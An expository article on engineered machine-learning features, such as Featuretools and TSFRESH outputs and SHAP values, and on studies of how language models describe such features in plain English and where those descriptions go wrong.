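# Using language models to describe engineered features in plain English, and whether the descriptions help people understand

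## What engineered features are and why people struggle to read them

In machine learning, a feature is a variable that a model uses to make a prediction. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, then use it to estimate the unknown outcome of another case, such as a patient, a loan or a student. Some features come straight from the records, like a student's age. Others are engineered, which means that a person or software computes them from the raw data with a formula, for example by averaging a student's test scores. Many engineered features have names and formulas that few people outside the development team can understand. Since 2023, researchers have used language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to describe such features in plain English for the people who work with the predictions.

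For example, the Open University, a British distance-learning university, has released records that can be used to predict whether a student will pass a course. *Open University Learning Analytics dataset* (Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal, 2017) describes these records, which cover 32,593 students in tables linked by student number. One table holds each student's age band, region, earlier education and final result. Another holds 173,912 assessment scores. A third has more than ten million rows, each giving the number of times a student clicked on one piece of online material on one day.

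Most prediction models cannot use these tables as they stand, because they need one row per student with the same columns for everyone. One student may have a dozen scores and hundreds of days of clicks, while another has three scores and a week of clicks. Reducing these records to a fixed set of numbers is called feature engineering, and it is slow work. *AutoML Feature Engineering for Student Modeling Yields High Accuracy, but Limited Interpretability* (Bosch, 2021) cites an estimate that developing student models cost nearly $75,000 in one especially expensive case, much of it for experts' time. Automated feature engineering uses software to construct many candidate features from the raw data and keep the useful ones.

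### How software builds features

Featuretools, a Python programming library, works on linked tables like the Open University's. It uses small operations called primitives. An aggregation primitive takes many rows belonging to one student and returns a single value, such as a count, a sum or a mean. A transform primitive turns one value into another, such as a date into a month. The library stacks primitives by feeding the output of one into the next. The Featuretools documentation page *Deep Feature Synthesis* gives an example from a shop, `MEAN(sessions.SUM(transactions.amount))`, which has to be read from the inside out. `SUM` adds up the amounts a customer spent in each session, then `MEAN` averages those totals over all the customer's sessions. The result is the customer's average spending per session, which is a feature of depth two because it stacks two primitives.

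The same steps apply to student data. Suppose a student clicked on one page 3 times on Monday and 5 times on Tuesday, and on another page 10 times on Wednesday. Summing by page gives 8 and 10, and the mean of those sums is 9 clicks per page. Featuretools can also add conditions, so that a feature counts only the actions on one test question. Each new table, primitive or condition combines with the existing ones, so the list of features grows very quickly.

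TSFRESH takes a time series, a sequence of numbers in order of time such as a student's daily clicks, and runs many calculators on it. TSFRESH's *Overview on extracted features* lists calculators for sums of squares, means, medians, counts of peaks, several kinds of entropy and the coefficients of a wavelet transform, a signal-processing technique. Many calculators take settings, and each combination of calculator and setting produces a separate feature. In the example in TSFRESH's *Feature extraction settings*, requesting the length of the series and one test of its spread at two thresholds yields three features. *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025) reports that 63 methods yield up to 800 features from a single series. A handful of series per student can therefore produce thousands of features.

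Most of these features will have nothing to do with passing the course. *Distributed and parallel time series feature extraction for industrial big data applications* (2016) introduced the method's filtering step, which tests whether each feature is statistically related to the outcome. The step then corrects for the number of tests, because among thousands of useless features, some will appear related to the outcome by chance.

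The names that come out of this process serve the software first. Under the rule in tsfresh's *Feature Calculator Naming*, a name strings together the series, the calculator and every setting, so that the program can work back from a column heading to the computation. Tang and Bosch, in *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, set three names from the prediction of student performance side by side:

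| Who or what made it | Raw name | Tang and Bosch's reading, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| A human expert | `score_higher_than_mean` | How many of the student's test scores were above the class average |
| Featuretools | `MAX(assessmentsmerged.CUM_COUNT (assessment_type))` | The largest value of a running count of assignments submitted |
| TSFRESH | `mouse_click_left` (the series), joined to `_agg_linear_trend_attr_"rvalue"__chunk_len_5__f_agg_"mean"` (the calculator and its settings) | The correlation of a line through average mouse clicks in the last 5 actions |

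The expert's feature name is nearly a description, although a reader could mistake the count for a yes-or-no feature. The Featuretools name is a roundabout description of the number of assignments submitted. A running count never goes down, so its largest value is its final value.

The TSFRESH name is harder, and the English reading of it is slightly wrong, even though it came from researchers who know these tools well. According to the tsfresh reference pages, this calculator cuts the whole series into consecutive chunks (here of five values each), averages each chunk, and fits a straight line to the averages. It therefore covers every block of five, not only the last five actions. The setting `rvalue` returns the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the averages follow a line, not how steep the line is. Chunk averages of 4, 5 and 6 clicks give a correlation of 1, and so do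 averages of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. Averages of 4, 6 and 5 give 0.5. Anyone who reads the feature as "how fast the student's clicking increased" will misjudge all three students.

### More predictive, harder to read

Bosch had earlier measured the benefits and drawbacks of this kind of automation. The data came from a competition built on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school test, and were logs of eighth-grade students working through a timed math assessment. The outcome was time management, defined as whether a student would finish every problem in the second half of the test without rushing any of them. Bosch had outcomes for 1,232 students. From the full 30-minute logs, Featuretools produced 2,980 features, TSFRESH produced 460, and Bosch brainstormed 990, for a total of 4,430. TSFRESH's built-in filter often kept none of its features, so Bosch wrote a different selection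 procedure, which kept 530 of the total.

To compare features from the three sources, Bosch trained a small model on each feature alone and scored it by AUC. AUC is the chance that, given one random student who managed the time well and one who did not, the model ranks the first higher. Guessing scores .5. TSFRESH features averaged .530, the hand-made ones .512 and Featuretools .502. The features were weak predictors individually, but combining them took Bosch's entry to third place in the competition.

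However, the two best single features, at .657 and .654, were both hand-made, and Bosch had derived them directly from the definition of the outcome. The next three came from TSFRESH. Bosch also cautions that a task about timing favors a tool that computes mostly timing statistics. The study suggests that automated features can compete with an expert's for far less effort, but it does not show that they are better in general.

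Bosch then asked six researchers, all with published work in educational data mining and experience with features from student logs, to judge the five most predictive features from each source. They saw a written definition of each feature, in random order and with no indication of its source. They rated how much effort the definition took to understand and how much they could infer from the feature about a student's learning experience. They found the hand-made features much easier to understand and could infer much more from them. When the respondents then saw the raw names, they found TSFRESH's the hardest to guess a definition from. Featuretools' names were almost as easy to guess from as the hand-made ones because they spell out most of the formula, although one respondent remarked that parsing them took work.

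Six people are too few for firm statistics, and Bosch calls the survey exploratory. The respondents rated definitions in words, which Bosch had put together from software manuals and research papers, a process the article describes as laborious. One definition reads "Per-problem seconds, absolute energy". "Absolute energy" means the sum of the squared times, but even a reader who learns this may wonder what it reveals about a thirteen-year-old doing fractions. Other features were easy to read but odd. One recorded whether the test took place on a Monday, and Bosch questions whether anyone should use that to predict a student's time management.

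### What makes a feature interpretable

"Interpretable", then, covers several different things. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, tried to separate them, drawing on projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring. In the child welfare project, social workers who screen reports of possible abuse received a risk score from a model with more than 400 features. People had chosen the features by hand and worded them in ordinary language. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features anyway, more than from the model or the type of explanation. When the team reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features, only 30 offered any definition or measure of the idea. Their own taxonomy has ten properties:

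| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The feature correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts the format without error | "Color is blue", true or false, in place of a list of colors |
| Model-ready | The feature has the exact form the developers intended for the model | Horsepower on a normalized scale |
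| Readable | Users know all the words and codes | `x12` fails |
| Human-worded | The phrasing is the one most natural to users | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | The feature refers to a real-world quantity that users can reason about | Age passes; the logarithm of humidity may not |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to expect a link with the outcome | A screener could not see why parents' missing birth dates would lower a child's risk |
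| Abstract concept | The feature combines several others into an idea that users already have | "Participation", from hours of video and homework attempts |
| Trackable | Users can trace the value to the raw data | Mean heart rate, next to the recorded signal |
| Simulatable | Users can recompute the value themselves | "Test grade over time" fails, as it could be a slope or a difference |

The properties can conflict. The TSFRESH name about mouse clicks is nearly unreadable, but it includes all the settings, so a person with the manual could recompute the feature exactly. The expert's `score_higher_than_mean` is easy to read but doesn't specify exactly how to calculate the feature.

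Zytek and colleagues hold that written definitions can often make a feature readable, trackable or simulatable, but that developers can only get meaningful features by choosing them carefully. A clearer description of a feature about Mondays, for example, would not make Monday a good reason for a prediction. Friendlier wording can also hide what influenced a prediction. In one of their examples, a developer folds race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", and the people who read the explanation never learn that race affected the prediction.

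### SHAP values

Feature names matter most when someone asks why a model made a particular prediction, because the usual answer is a list of features with a number beside each. A common choice for the number is the SHAP value, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It says how far one feature moved one prediction up or down from the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For feature $i$ the formula is

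$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's expected prediction given only the values of the features in $S$. The bracket is the change in that prediction when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front weights each change so that the sum is the average change over every possible order of adding the features.

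Suppose a model uses two features, test scores and clicks on the course pages, to predict whether students will pass. On average, it gives them a 60% chance. One student has high scores and few clicks. The model's expected prediction for this student is 80% given only the scores, 50% given only the clicks, and 76% given both.

- If the scores come first, they add 20 points (60 to 80), and the clicks then take away 4 (80 to 76).
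- If the clicks come first, they take away 10 points (60 to 50), and the scores then add 26 (50 to 76).

With two features, each order has a weight of one half. The SHAP value is (20 + 26) / 2 = +23 points for the scores and (−10 − 4) / 2 = −7 points for the clicks. They add up to +16, the difference between the average of 60% and this student's 76%. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up a prediction adds up like this, gives nothing to an absent feature, and never lowers a feature's share when the model is changed to depend on it more.

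Calculating exact values takes a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with each added feature, and twenty features already make over a million. Software therefore generally approximates the values, often by treating the features as independent of one another. The values also describe only the model, so −7 points for few clicks doesn't mean that this student would gain 7 points by clicking more. To interpret a value, a reader also has to understand the feature's name. A teacher can discuss "+23 points from test scores" with a student, but if "+23 points" appears beside the mouse-click feature above, the teacher can't tell what quantity it refers to.

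### Language models, and three questions about their text

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, and then train further to follow instructions. The text includes program code, software manuals and statistics textbooks as well as everyday prose. A model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, can therefore turn a formula and its documentation into an English sentence, a task that Bosch found laborious for ten automated features. Featuretools already has a function that generates English descriptions without a language model. It uses fixed rules to build these template descriptions from the parts of a formula, so it does not simplify "the maximum of a running count" to "the total". A language model can make that simplification, but it can also write an equally fluent sentence that is wrong.

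A description of a feature is accurate if it matches what the feature computes or, for a pattern that a neural network learned in training, what the pattern responds to. A sentence about a SHAP value must match the feature's contribution to the prediction.

Whether the reader understands a description is a separate question, and researchers measure it in two ways that can disagree. Perceived understanding is how well readers say they understand, which Bosch's survey measured with ratings of effort and insight. Tested understanding is how well they answer questions that have right answers, such as what the model will predict for a new student. Zytek and colleagues found only one paper in their review that had quantified interpretability with a user study. Its 35 participants received each feature's definition and formula and had to calculate the feature's value on new data. The phrase "in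 the last 5 actions" would probably score well on perceived understanding because it is easy to follow, but a reader who trusted it would calculate the feature's value incorrectly.

A third question is whether descriptions help readers make better decisions. Readers can accept a model's prediction when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). Tang and Bosch counted both errors, which they called "overcompliance" and "undercompliance", among college students who used a model's help to judge whether other students would pass. A clear and accurate description could reduce either error, but it could also make a wrong prediction more persuasive. An experiment can detect that effect only if some of the predictions people see are wrong.

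## Describing a feature from its formula or code

An engineered feature has an exact definition, so anyone who has the formula can check whether a description of it is right. The difficult part is deciding how much detail to keep, because a complete description is hard to read and a shorter one may fit several different formulas.

### Descriptions from templates

Featuretools' *Generating Feature Descriptions* explains how the library's `describe_feature` function builds descriptions from templates. Each primitive has a template, a phrase with a gap such as "the sum of {}", and the function fills the gap with a description of the primitive's input. If that input is another computed feature, the function describes it using that feature's own template, and continues until it reaches the original columns. It can do this because every feature stores its primitive and links to its inputs. Alteryx,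 the company behind the library, uses the same links to draw diagrams that trace a feature back to the raw data.

The description of `MONTH(birthday)` is short and clear: "The month of the 'birthday'." The description of `MODE(sessions.MODE(transactions.product_id))` is a 34-word sentence that begins "The most frequently occurring value of the most frequently occurring value" and then mentions transactions, sessions and customers.

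The template's sentence is clumsy because it keeps the steps in order, but shortening it to "the product this customer buys most often" would be wrong, because the order can change the answer. Suppose a customer buys product A five times in one session and product B once in each of two later sessions. The most frequent products in the three sessions are A, B and B, so the feature's value is B, even though the customer bought A more often.

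Users can improve the wording. If they describe the column `join_date` as "the date the customer joined", the function produces "The hour value of the date the customer joined." They can also describe an intermediate feature so that the function doesn't spell it out, or replace a template, for example with "the total of {}". The function inserts this text without checking it. In the guide, an explanation of how a custom description replaces `join_date` is followed by output that still describes `birthday`, probably because the examples pick features by their position in a list that has since changed.

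Templates give the same text every time. Similarly, *SequenceFeature.get_feature_descriptions* in aaanalysis describes features of protein sequences using fixed vocabularies to keep its wording consistent between runs.

Unlike a template, a language model can replace a formula with a familiar idea. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to work with automatically discovered formulas. In one case, the model matched `weight/height²` to an existing feature called `bmi`, the body mass index. Many readers know that term, and it is easier to discuss than a ratio. However, the name is only right if the weight is in kilograms and the height is in meters. A person of 70 kg and 1.75 m has a BMI of about 22.9, but the same formula in pounds and inches gives about 0.03. The formula does not include the units, so someone has to tell the language model what they are.

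### What goes into the prompt

*Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models* (Maddigan, Lensen and Xue, 2024) includes a complete prompt, the text sent to a language model. The team's system, GP4NLDR, uses genetic programming, which starts with random formulas, scores them, recombines and alters the best ones, and repeats this for many generations. The final formulas replace a long list of features with two or three new ones, and a chatbot answers questions about the result. The default language model was GPT-3.5, and the team wrote its test questions from the point of view of lay users.

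One of their datasets holds chemical measurements of 178 Italian wines of three types. The prompt for it had these parts:

| Part | Content for the wine data |
|---|---|
| Role | An expert on genetic programming who explains formulas |
| Notes on the method | What GP-MaL, the scoring method for the formulas, does, and how it differs from a variant |
| Operators | The meaning of each symbol, such as maximum or absolute difference |
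| Run settings | The dataset's name, the number of generations and so on |
| Columns | The names behind the codes `f0` to `f12`, such as alcohol and proline |
| Formulas | One for each of the two new features |
| Scores | How well a classifier told the wine types apart with the original features (0.9833) and with the two new ones (0.9333) |
| Length | About 80 words |
| Instructions | Use names, not codes; do not restate the formulas; state which features matter and try to explain why |
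| Background | Passages from research papers, when the question calls for them |

The prompt contains no rows of data, which protects privacy but leaves the model without the features' actual values. For datasets with more than 40 features, the software leaves out the column names to save space. The first request, for "an exciting summary of the results", is not neutrally worded.

The software finds the background passages through a technique called retrieval. It checks each question for nine keywords, such as `umap` and `tourn`, and if it finds one, it searches a small store of papers about the method and adds the most closely related passages to the prompt. The team found this necessary because GPT-3.5 had little information about such specialized terms. When they asked ChatGPT about GP-MaL through its ordinary website, it expanded the name to "Generative Pretrained Transformer for Malicious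 Software" and described this nonexistent method convincingly. Maddigan and colleagues report that their prompt and the retrieved passages mostly prevented such answers, but they know of no complete solution.

### Three questions for a chatbot

The first new feature for the wines is simply the original measurement of flavanoids, a group of plant compounds. The other combines proline (an amino acid), color intensity and alcohol. With $p$, $c$ and $a$ for these three measurements, its formula is

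$$\sigma\big(\max(0,\;p-c)\big)\times\max\big(0,\;|-0.5951-c|+\max(-0.8216,\;a)\big)$$

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The software had rescaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1, so much of the formula has no effect. Alcohol is never below −0.8216, color is never negative, and the second bracket is always positive. What remains is

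$$\sigma\big(\max(0,\;p-c)\big)\times(0.5951+c+a)$$

In words, the formula adds color, alcohol and a constant, then multiplies the sum by a factor. The factor is 0.5 when proline is at or below color, and rises to at most 0.73 as proline increases above color. A wine with proline 0.3, color 0.5 and alcohol 0.6 scores about 0.85. Raising its proline to 0.4 leaves the score unchanged, but raising it to 0.9 increases the score to about 1.01.

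When the team asked the chatbot to explain this feature further, its answer contained none of that. It listed the three measurements and added that proline contributes to flavor and quality, color reflects pigment concentration, and alcohol affects taste. A reader would learn which measurements the feature uses but not whether more proline raises or lowers the feature's value. The prompt probably contributed, since it told the chatbot to explain why features matter without restating the formulas. General knowledge about wine easily satisfies both instructions.

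One of the other two case studies used 34 observations about each of 358 patients with skin disease. Genetic programming had evolved three formulas to summarize each patient's data in three numbers. The team asked, "What if I am really old and itchy?" The chatbot correctly connected these words to the columns for age and itching, found neither in the formulas, and concluded that they were less relevant to determining the skin condition. That doesn't follow, because a symptom can be useful for diagnosis without appearing in that particular summary.

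The last case used photographs of 20 objects, with 1,024 pixels as the features. When asked for the ten most important pixels, the chatbot ranked them by how often they appeared in the formulas and how close they were to the outermost operation. This ranking can be wrong because a variable can appear many times in a formula without affecting its result.

*EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) presents a system that evolves rules for factory scheduling, which give each waiting job a priority based on 13 variables. The system asks ChatGPT 4.0 to explain rules and write new ones. Its prompt includes the scheduling problem, the rules, the meaning of each variable, the user's goals and the required output format. One rule in the sample output multiplies an expression by `NIQ − NIQ`, the number of jobs in the queue minus itself, so that part of the rule is always zero. The explanation describes the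 rule as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work, but doesn't mention that part of it has no effect.

Another explanation in the same output is wrong. It describes a rule as using "slack", the spare time a job has before it is due, but the rule printed next to it includes neither slack nor the due date. The rule uses transport time, two processing times, two measures of the queue and the number of remaining operations.

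Neither team tested whether people understood the explanations. Maddigan and colleagues compared the chatbot's answers with the formulas by hand and left testing with readers for future work. Xu and colleagues measured in detail how well their schedules performed, but did not score the accuracy of the explanations.

### One sentence that fits three calculations

Some descriptions contain no invented facts and still mislead. Take this TSFRESH feature, computed from the number of times a student clicked on a course's forum:

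`forumng__change_quantiles__f_agg_"var"__isabs_False__qh_0.6__ql_0.2`

*Can Students Understand AI Decisions Based on Variables Extracted via AutoML?*, a talk by Tang and Bosch, translates one feature as the variance of the difference in forum clicks, "excluding the lowest 20% and the highest 40% of values". Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. The translation reads well, but it doesn't specify which values to exclude, or when to exclude them.

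Suppose a student's clicks on ten days were 3, 4, 6, 0, 5, 4, 9, 12, 1 and 10. In the tsfresh source code, the function first finds a band between two quantiles of the student's own values, here the 20% point (2.6) and the 60% point (5.4). It then counts only the day-to-day "changes that start and end inside the corridor", according to a comment in the code. Two changes qualify, from 3 to 4 and from 5 to 4. Because `isabs` is False, they keep their signs, +1 and −1, so their average is 0 and their variance is 1.

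A reader of the English sentence could easily do something else:

| Reading | Changes that remain | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a change only if both days are in the band (the actual function) | +1, −1 | 1 |
| Remove the days outside the band, then take changes between the days left (3, 4, 5, 4) | +1, +1, −1 | 0.89 |
| Take all nine changes, then remove the lowest 20% and the highest 40% of them | −1, +1, +2 | 1.56 |

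The third reading may be the most natural, since "values" could well refer to the differences. A reader could also take "the lowest 20%" to mean the least active students in the class.

A more careful description might be: "How much this student's forum clicks varied from one day to the next, counting only pairs of consecutive days when the student was neither in their quietest 20% of days nor in their busiest 40%." It is longer, and a teacher may still wonder why anyone would want this number, but it rules out the two wrong calculations in the table.

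### How descriptions go wrong

These cases suggest four kinds of error, which need different remedies.

The simplest error is a wrong parameter, where the text describes a setting that the feature does not have or misinterprets one that it does. For example, a description might say "in the last 5 actions" when the feature uses every block of five actions. The software's own documentation can cause such errors. The documentation of `change_quantiles` describes an average of absolute changes, but the user can instead choose the variance of signed changes, as here. The same file describes `count_above` as the percentage of values higher than a threshold, but the code also counts values equal to the threshold. With a threshold of zero, a reader would expect the share of days on which a student clicked at all, but the code returns 1 for every student because no click count is below zero. A language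 model that receives only the documentation will repeat these mistakes, so it should also receive the code and the actual settings.

A missing order of operations is harder to notice, because every word in the description can be correct. "Most frequent", "product" and "customer" all belong in a description of the shopping feature, and the forum sentence has all the right numbers, but these words and numbers don't show which step comes first. The more steps a feature has, the more ways there are to get the order wrong.

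A language model can also invent a purpose for a feature. A formula rarely shows why it was created, and an evolved formula exists only because it scored well. If a prompt asks why proline matters, the model will supply a reason from general knowledge, and the reader cannot tell which parts of the answer came from the formula. The remedy is to ask for the calculation and the interpretation separately, or to leave out the interpretation.

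Finally, a description can confuse what a feature computes with what it means. The forum feature returns 0 whenever the two edges of the band coincide. This happens for a student with exactly five clicks every day, but also for one with no clicks on eight days and a burst of activity on the other two. It would therefore be misleading to describe the feature as a measure of how steadily a student takes part, with low values for steady students. The chatbot's answer about itching patients had the same problem, because it treated absence from a formula as a fact about skin disease.

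It is unknown how common such errors are in descriptions of features, but one study counted them in descriptions of ordinary program code. For *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) asked three language models to describe 180 Java methods (small units of a program) and checked all 540 descriptions by hand. About a fifth of GPT-4's descriptions contained a false statement, compared with a third of GPT-3's and at least half of those from StarCoder, an open model. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are probably out of date.

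Some of the incorrect descriptions misstated what the developer intended, and others referred to code that did not exist. The two more common types of error were about what the method did. In one, the model lacked information about other code that the method relied on. In the other, it had all the information it needed, so more context would not have helped. For example, one method returned a special "not a number" value if an input was zero or negative, but the model wrote that it raised an error.

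Kang and colleagues also tested nine automated methods for spotting false descriptions on 141 GPT-3 descriptions that they could judge clearly. The methods included measuring similarity to a human-written description and asking a language model whether the text and code agreed. None showed a statistically significant relationship with accuracy.

### Rebuilding the code from the description

A more direct check is to translate the description back into a formula or program. One language model describes the original, and another reconstructs it from the description alone. Ordinary software then runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. Researchers have used this check since at least 2023, when *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* screened GPT-4's descriptions of functions this way and *What It Wants Me To Say* measured how often code regenerated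 from a plain-language version produced the same output as the original.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, applied the idea to formulas that software had fitted to data. They measured the error of a description as the largest gap between the two formulas:

$$\text{error}=\max_{1\le i\le 200}\big|r(x_i)-f(x_i)\big|$$

Here $f$ is the original formula, $r$ is the formula rebuilt from the description, and $x_1$ to $x_{200}$ are 200 inputs spread evenly over the possible range. A description passes if the largest gap between $f$ and $r$ at these inputs is at most 2% of the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies.

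The system starts with the least detailed description and adds detail only if the test fails. There are five levels:

1. the overall trend
2. each term and the direction of its effect
3. the relative size of the effects
4. curves and interactions between variables
5. a full account of every term

Copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, did both jobs, with different instructions for each. Of 250 runs on five datasets, 84% produced a description that passed. About 63% of the successes came at the second level and 5% at the first. The pass rate was 62% on the hardest dataset, whose formulas combined curves and interactions. Every run passed on the easiest dataset, where the formula was always one variable times another.

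The test catches wrong parameters and missing steps, since either normally changes the output. The chatbot's answer about the wine feature would fail, because nobody could reconstruct a formula from three names and some remarks about flavor. The test also measures the accuracy of a description separately from the quality of the formula. On one dataset, the fitted formulas explained only 12% to 30% of the variation in the outcome, but 90% of the runs still produced accurate descriptions of them.

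There are reasons to be careful with the 84%. The formulas were small, with at most 17 numbers, variables and operations. If the first reconstruction was wrong, the model could see its own wrong formula and how large the error was before it tried again, which a human reader could not. A description of a formula with several coefficients must presumably include them in some form for the reconstruction to pass within 2%, so even the "simple" descriptions may be close to the formula written out in words. Repeated runs on the same formula also often needed different levels of detail, and on four of the five datasets this variation was larger than the variation between formulas.

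Real program code is much harder to recover. Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, had GPT-4o-mini describe 40 functions from open-source projects and rebuild them from those descriptions, ten times each. When they asked for precise descriptions, only 2% of the rebuilt functions behaved the same as the originals in tests. Another 65.5% ran but behaved differently, and the rest crashed. In one case, the original function added a space before a comment unless the comment began with one of several punctuation marks. The description didn't list the marks, and the model guessed them incorrectly.

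That figure makes the descriptions look worse than they were. Hamidi and colleagues wanted faulty copies, which programmers use to find gaps in their tests, and they counted any difference in any test as a failure. Many of the functions depended on other parts of their project, which the rebuilding model was not given. The originals also contained known bugs, so a description of what a function was supposed to do could lead to a better program that still counted as a failure. A feature such as `change_quantiles` falls between these functions and a fitted formula. It is self-contained, like the formula, but has special cases, such as the rule that returns 0, which a short description will leave out.

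The rebuilding test can also pass a description that most people would misread. If the second model already knows TSFRESH, it may recognize the function from the vague sentence about forum clicks and write the correct code from memory. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) likewise cautions that a successful back-translation does not always mean the first translation was correct. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) offers a partial remedy, which is to repeat the test with an empty description such as "TODO: Implement." and see how much the real one improves the result. Hiding the feature's name would also help. Asking for several reconstructions would help show whether the sentence is ambiguous, as it would be if some gave 1, others 0.89 and others 1.56.

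A test can also miss an error if its inputs are poorly chosen. In the ten days of forum clicks above, the average absolute change inside the band and the variance both equal 1, so testing on that student alone would not reveal that the documentation's description is wrong. If both changes had been +1, the variance would have been 0 and the average absolute change still 1, revealing the error. Evenly spread random inputs may also miss the students who matter most here, those who hardly ever click, so a good test set needs some real students and some deliberately odd ones.

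Kang and colleagues developed a check in which a language model turns the claims in a description into small tests, and software runs them on the original code. For instance, the claim that a method raises an error for negative inputs becomes a test that supplies a negative input and checks for the error. Accurate descriptions passed significantly more of these tests than descriptions that misstated the code's behavior. This check is less demanding than rebuilding because the claims must be true but need not be complete, so it suits short descriptions for lay readers, which leave things out on purpose. Neither approach can test a claim about purpose, such as proline's contribution to flavor, because there is nothing to run.

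Neither method tests whether the text is readable. Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, used rebuilding to grade 6,380 explanations of short programs that students had written in exams. GPT-4 turned each explanation into code, and the student got the point if the code passed every test. Agreement with human graders was moderate, at .58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In most disagreements, the software gave the point and the human graders didn't. For example, it accepted "the sum of the elements divided by the length of the list", while the human graders wanted students to recognize an average. The 34-word template sentence about the most frequent value of the most frequent value would probably pass this kind of grading too.

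## Having the language model build the feature and explain it

A language model can invent a feature and supply its formula, its name and a reason for using it, instead of describing an existing formula that nobody designed to be read. Given a table of patients with columns for temperature and runny nose, a model can propose "fever with a runny nose", write the code that computes it, and explain why it might help to predict an illness. The name is far easier to read than any that TSFRESH produces, but the explanation can still be wrong.

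### The CAAFE loop

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, introduced an early and widely used system of this kind, called CAAFE (Context-Aware Automated Feature Engineering). It works in rounds:

1. The user supplies a description of the dataset and the outcome to predict. The software adds the column names, the data types, the share of missing values and ten random rows.
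2. GPT-4 writes Python code that adds one new column. Above the code it writes a comment with the feature's name, a line labeled "Usefulness" that explains what the feature adds, and some sample inputs.
3. The software runs the code. If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again in the next round.
4. The software trains a classifier with and without the new column, and compares the two on held-out data, meaning rows that the classifier did not see in training. It does this for ten random splits of the data.
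5. If accuracy and AUC improve on average, the column stays. Otherwise the software discards it.

The process ends after ten rounds. Across 14 small datasets, CAAFE with GPT-4 raised the mean AUC of TabPFN, a neural network for small tables, from 0.798 to 0.822. Results improved on 11 of the datasets with GPT-4, but on only six with GPT-3.5.

About three quarters of the average gain comes from one dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games, where the task is to tell whether x has won. AUC there rose from 0.699 to 0.954. The team had cut this dataset to a tenth of its size because TabPFN could otherwise solve it perfectly without help. Without tic-tac-toe, the mean gain is about 0.006. The next largest gain, 0.038, was on a balance-scale dataset whose description states the exact rule for which side tips. CAAFE evidently works best when the outcome follows a rule that GPT-4 can write down. For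 credit risk, where no such rule exists, AUC went from 0.7824 to 0.7832.

### A stated reason and a tested one

A CAAFE comment claims that the column measures a certain thing, that it helps predict the outcome, and that it helps for a particular reason. The loop tests only whether the column helps predict the outcome.

The tic-tac-toe example run that Hollmann and colleagues print shows that the loop can keep a feature whose explanation is wrong. GPT-4 added a column called `number-of-o-wins` and explained that the number of ways o can win is useful for predicting whether o has won. The code counts lines in which all three squares have the value 2. The prompt never states which number stands for which player, but in its sample rows, boards with three 2s in a line are wins for x. The column therefore counts x's winning lines, and its name and explanation refer to the wrong player. The loop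 kept it because AUC rose from 0.987 to 1.000. The classifier doesn't use column names, so the wrong name didn't affect this score. But a person who saw "number of o wins: 1" next to the prediction "x has won" would reasonably conclude that the classifier was broken.

The model's reason for a feature can also get the direction of the effect wrong. For a dataset of children with sore throats, where the task was to predict a positive test for strep, GPT-4 combined fever and a runny nose into one column. Its comment described them as two of the most common symptoms of respiratory infections, including strep throat. Doctors usually take a runny nose as a sign of a virus rather than strep. The column could still improve the predictions, because the classifier learns from the data whether a feature raises or lowers the chance of strep. A few more lines of code could check the direction by comparing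 the rate of strep in children with both symptoms to the rate in the other children.

Newer systems have the same gap. Zou, Utke and colleagues (2026), in *PromptFE*, ask a language model for a formula, a description and a statement of usefulness in a single reply. One of their examples predicts whether credit card customers in Taiwan will default. With $s$ for the September bill and $a$ for the August bill, the feature is

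$$s\times\log|s-a|$$

According to the model's explanation, the feature "captures the change in the bill amount from August to September", and large swings could be a sign of financial distress. But the formula multiplies the logarithm of the change by the September bill, so the size of the bill matters more than the change. A customer whose bill rose from 49,900 to 50,000 scores about 230,000 (with natural logarithms), more than five times the score of about 41,000 for a customer whose bill rose from 1,000 to 5,000. The explanation also omits that the formula uses the absolute value of the change, so customers with equal September bills get the same score whether their bill rose or fell by 1,000.

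An experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that a feature can improve predictions without a good reason behind it. They had GPT-4 search for formulas without seeing the dataset's description or the meaning of its columns. Averaged over seven datasets and three types of prediction model, the score was 0.681 with the raw columns, 0.708 with features found this way and 0.719 with features found using the full description. GPT-4 therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement without knowing what any column meant. In CAAFE, by contrast, hiding the names and descriptions removed nearly all of the gain (AUC fell from 0.822 to 0.800), though that result too is probably due mostly to a few datasets with simple rules.

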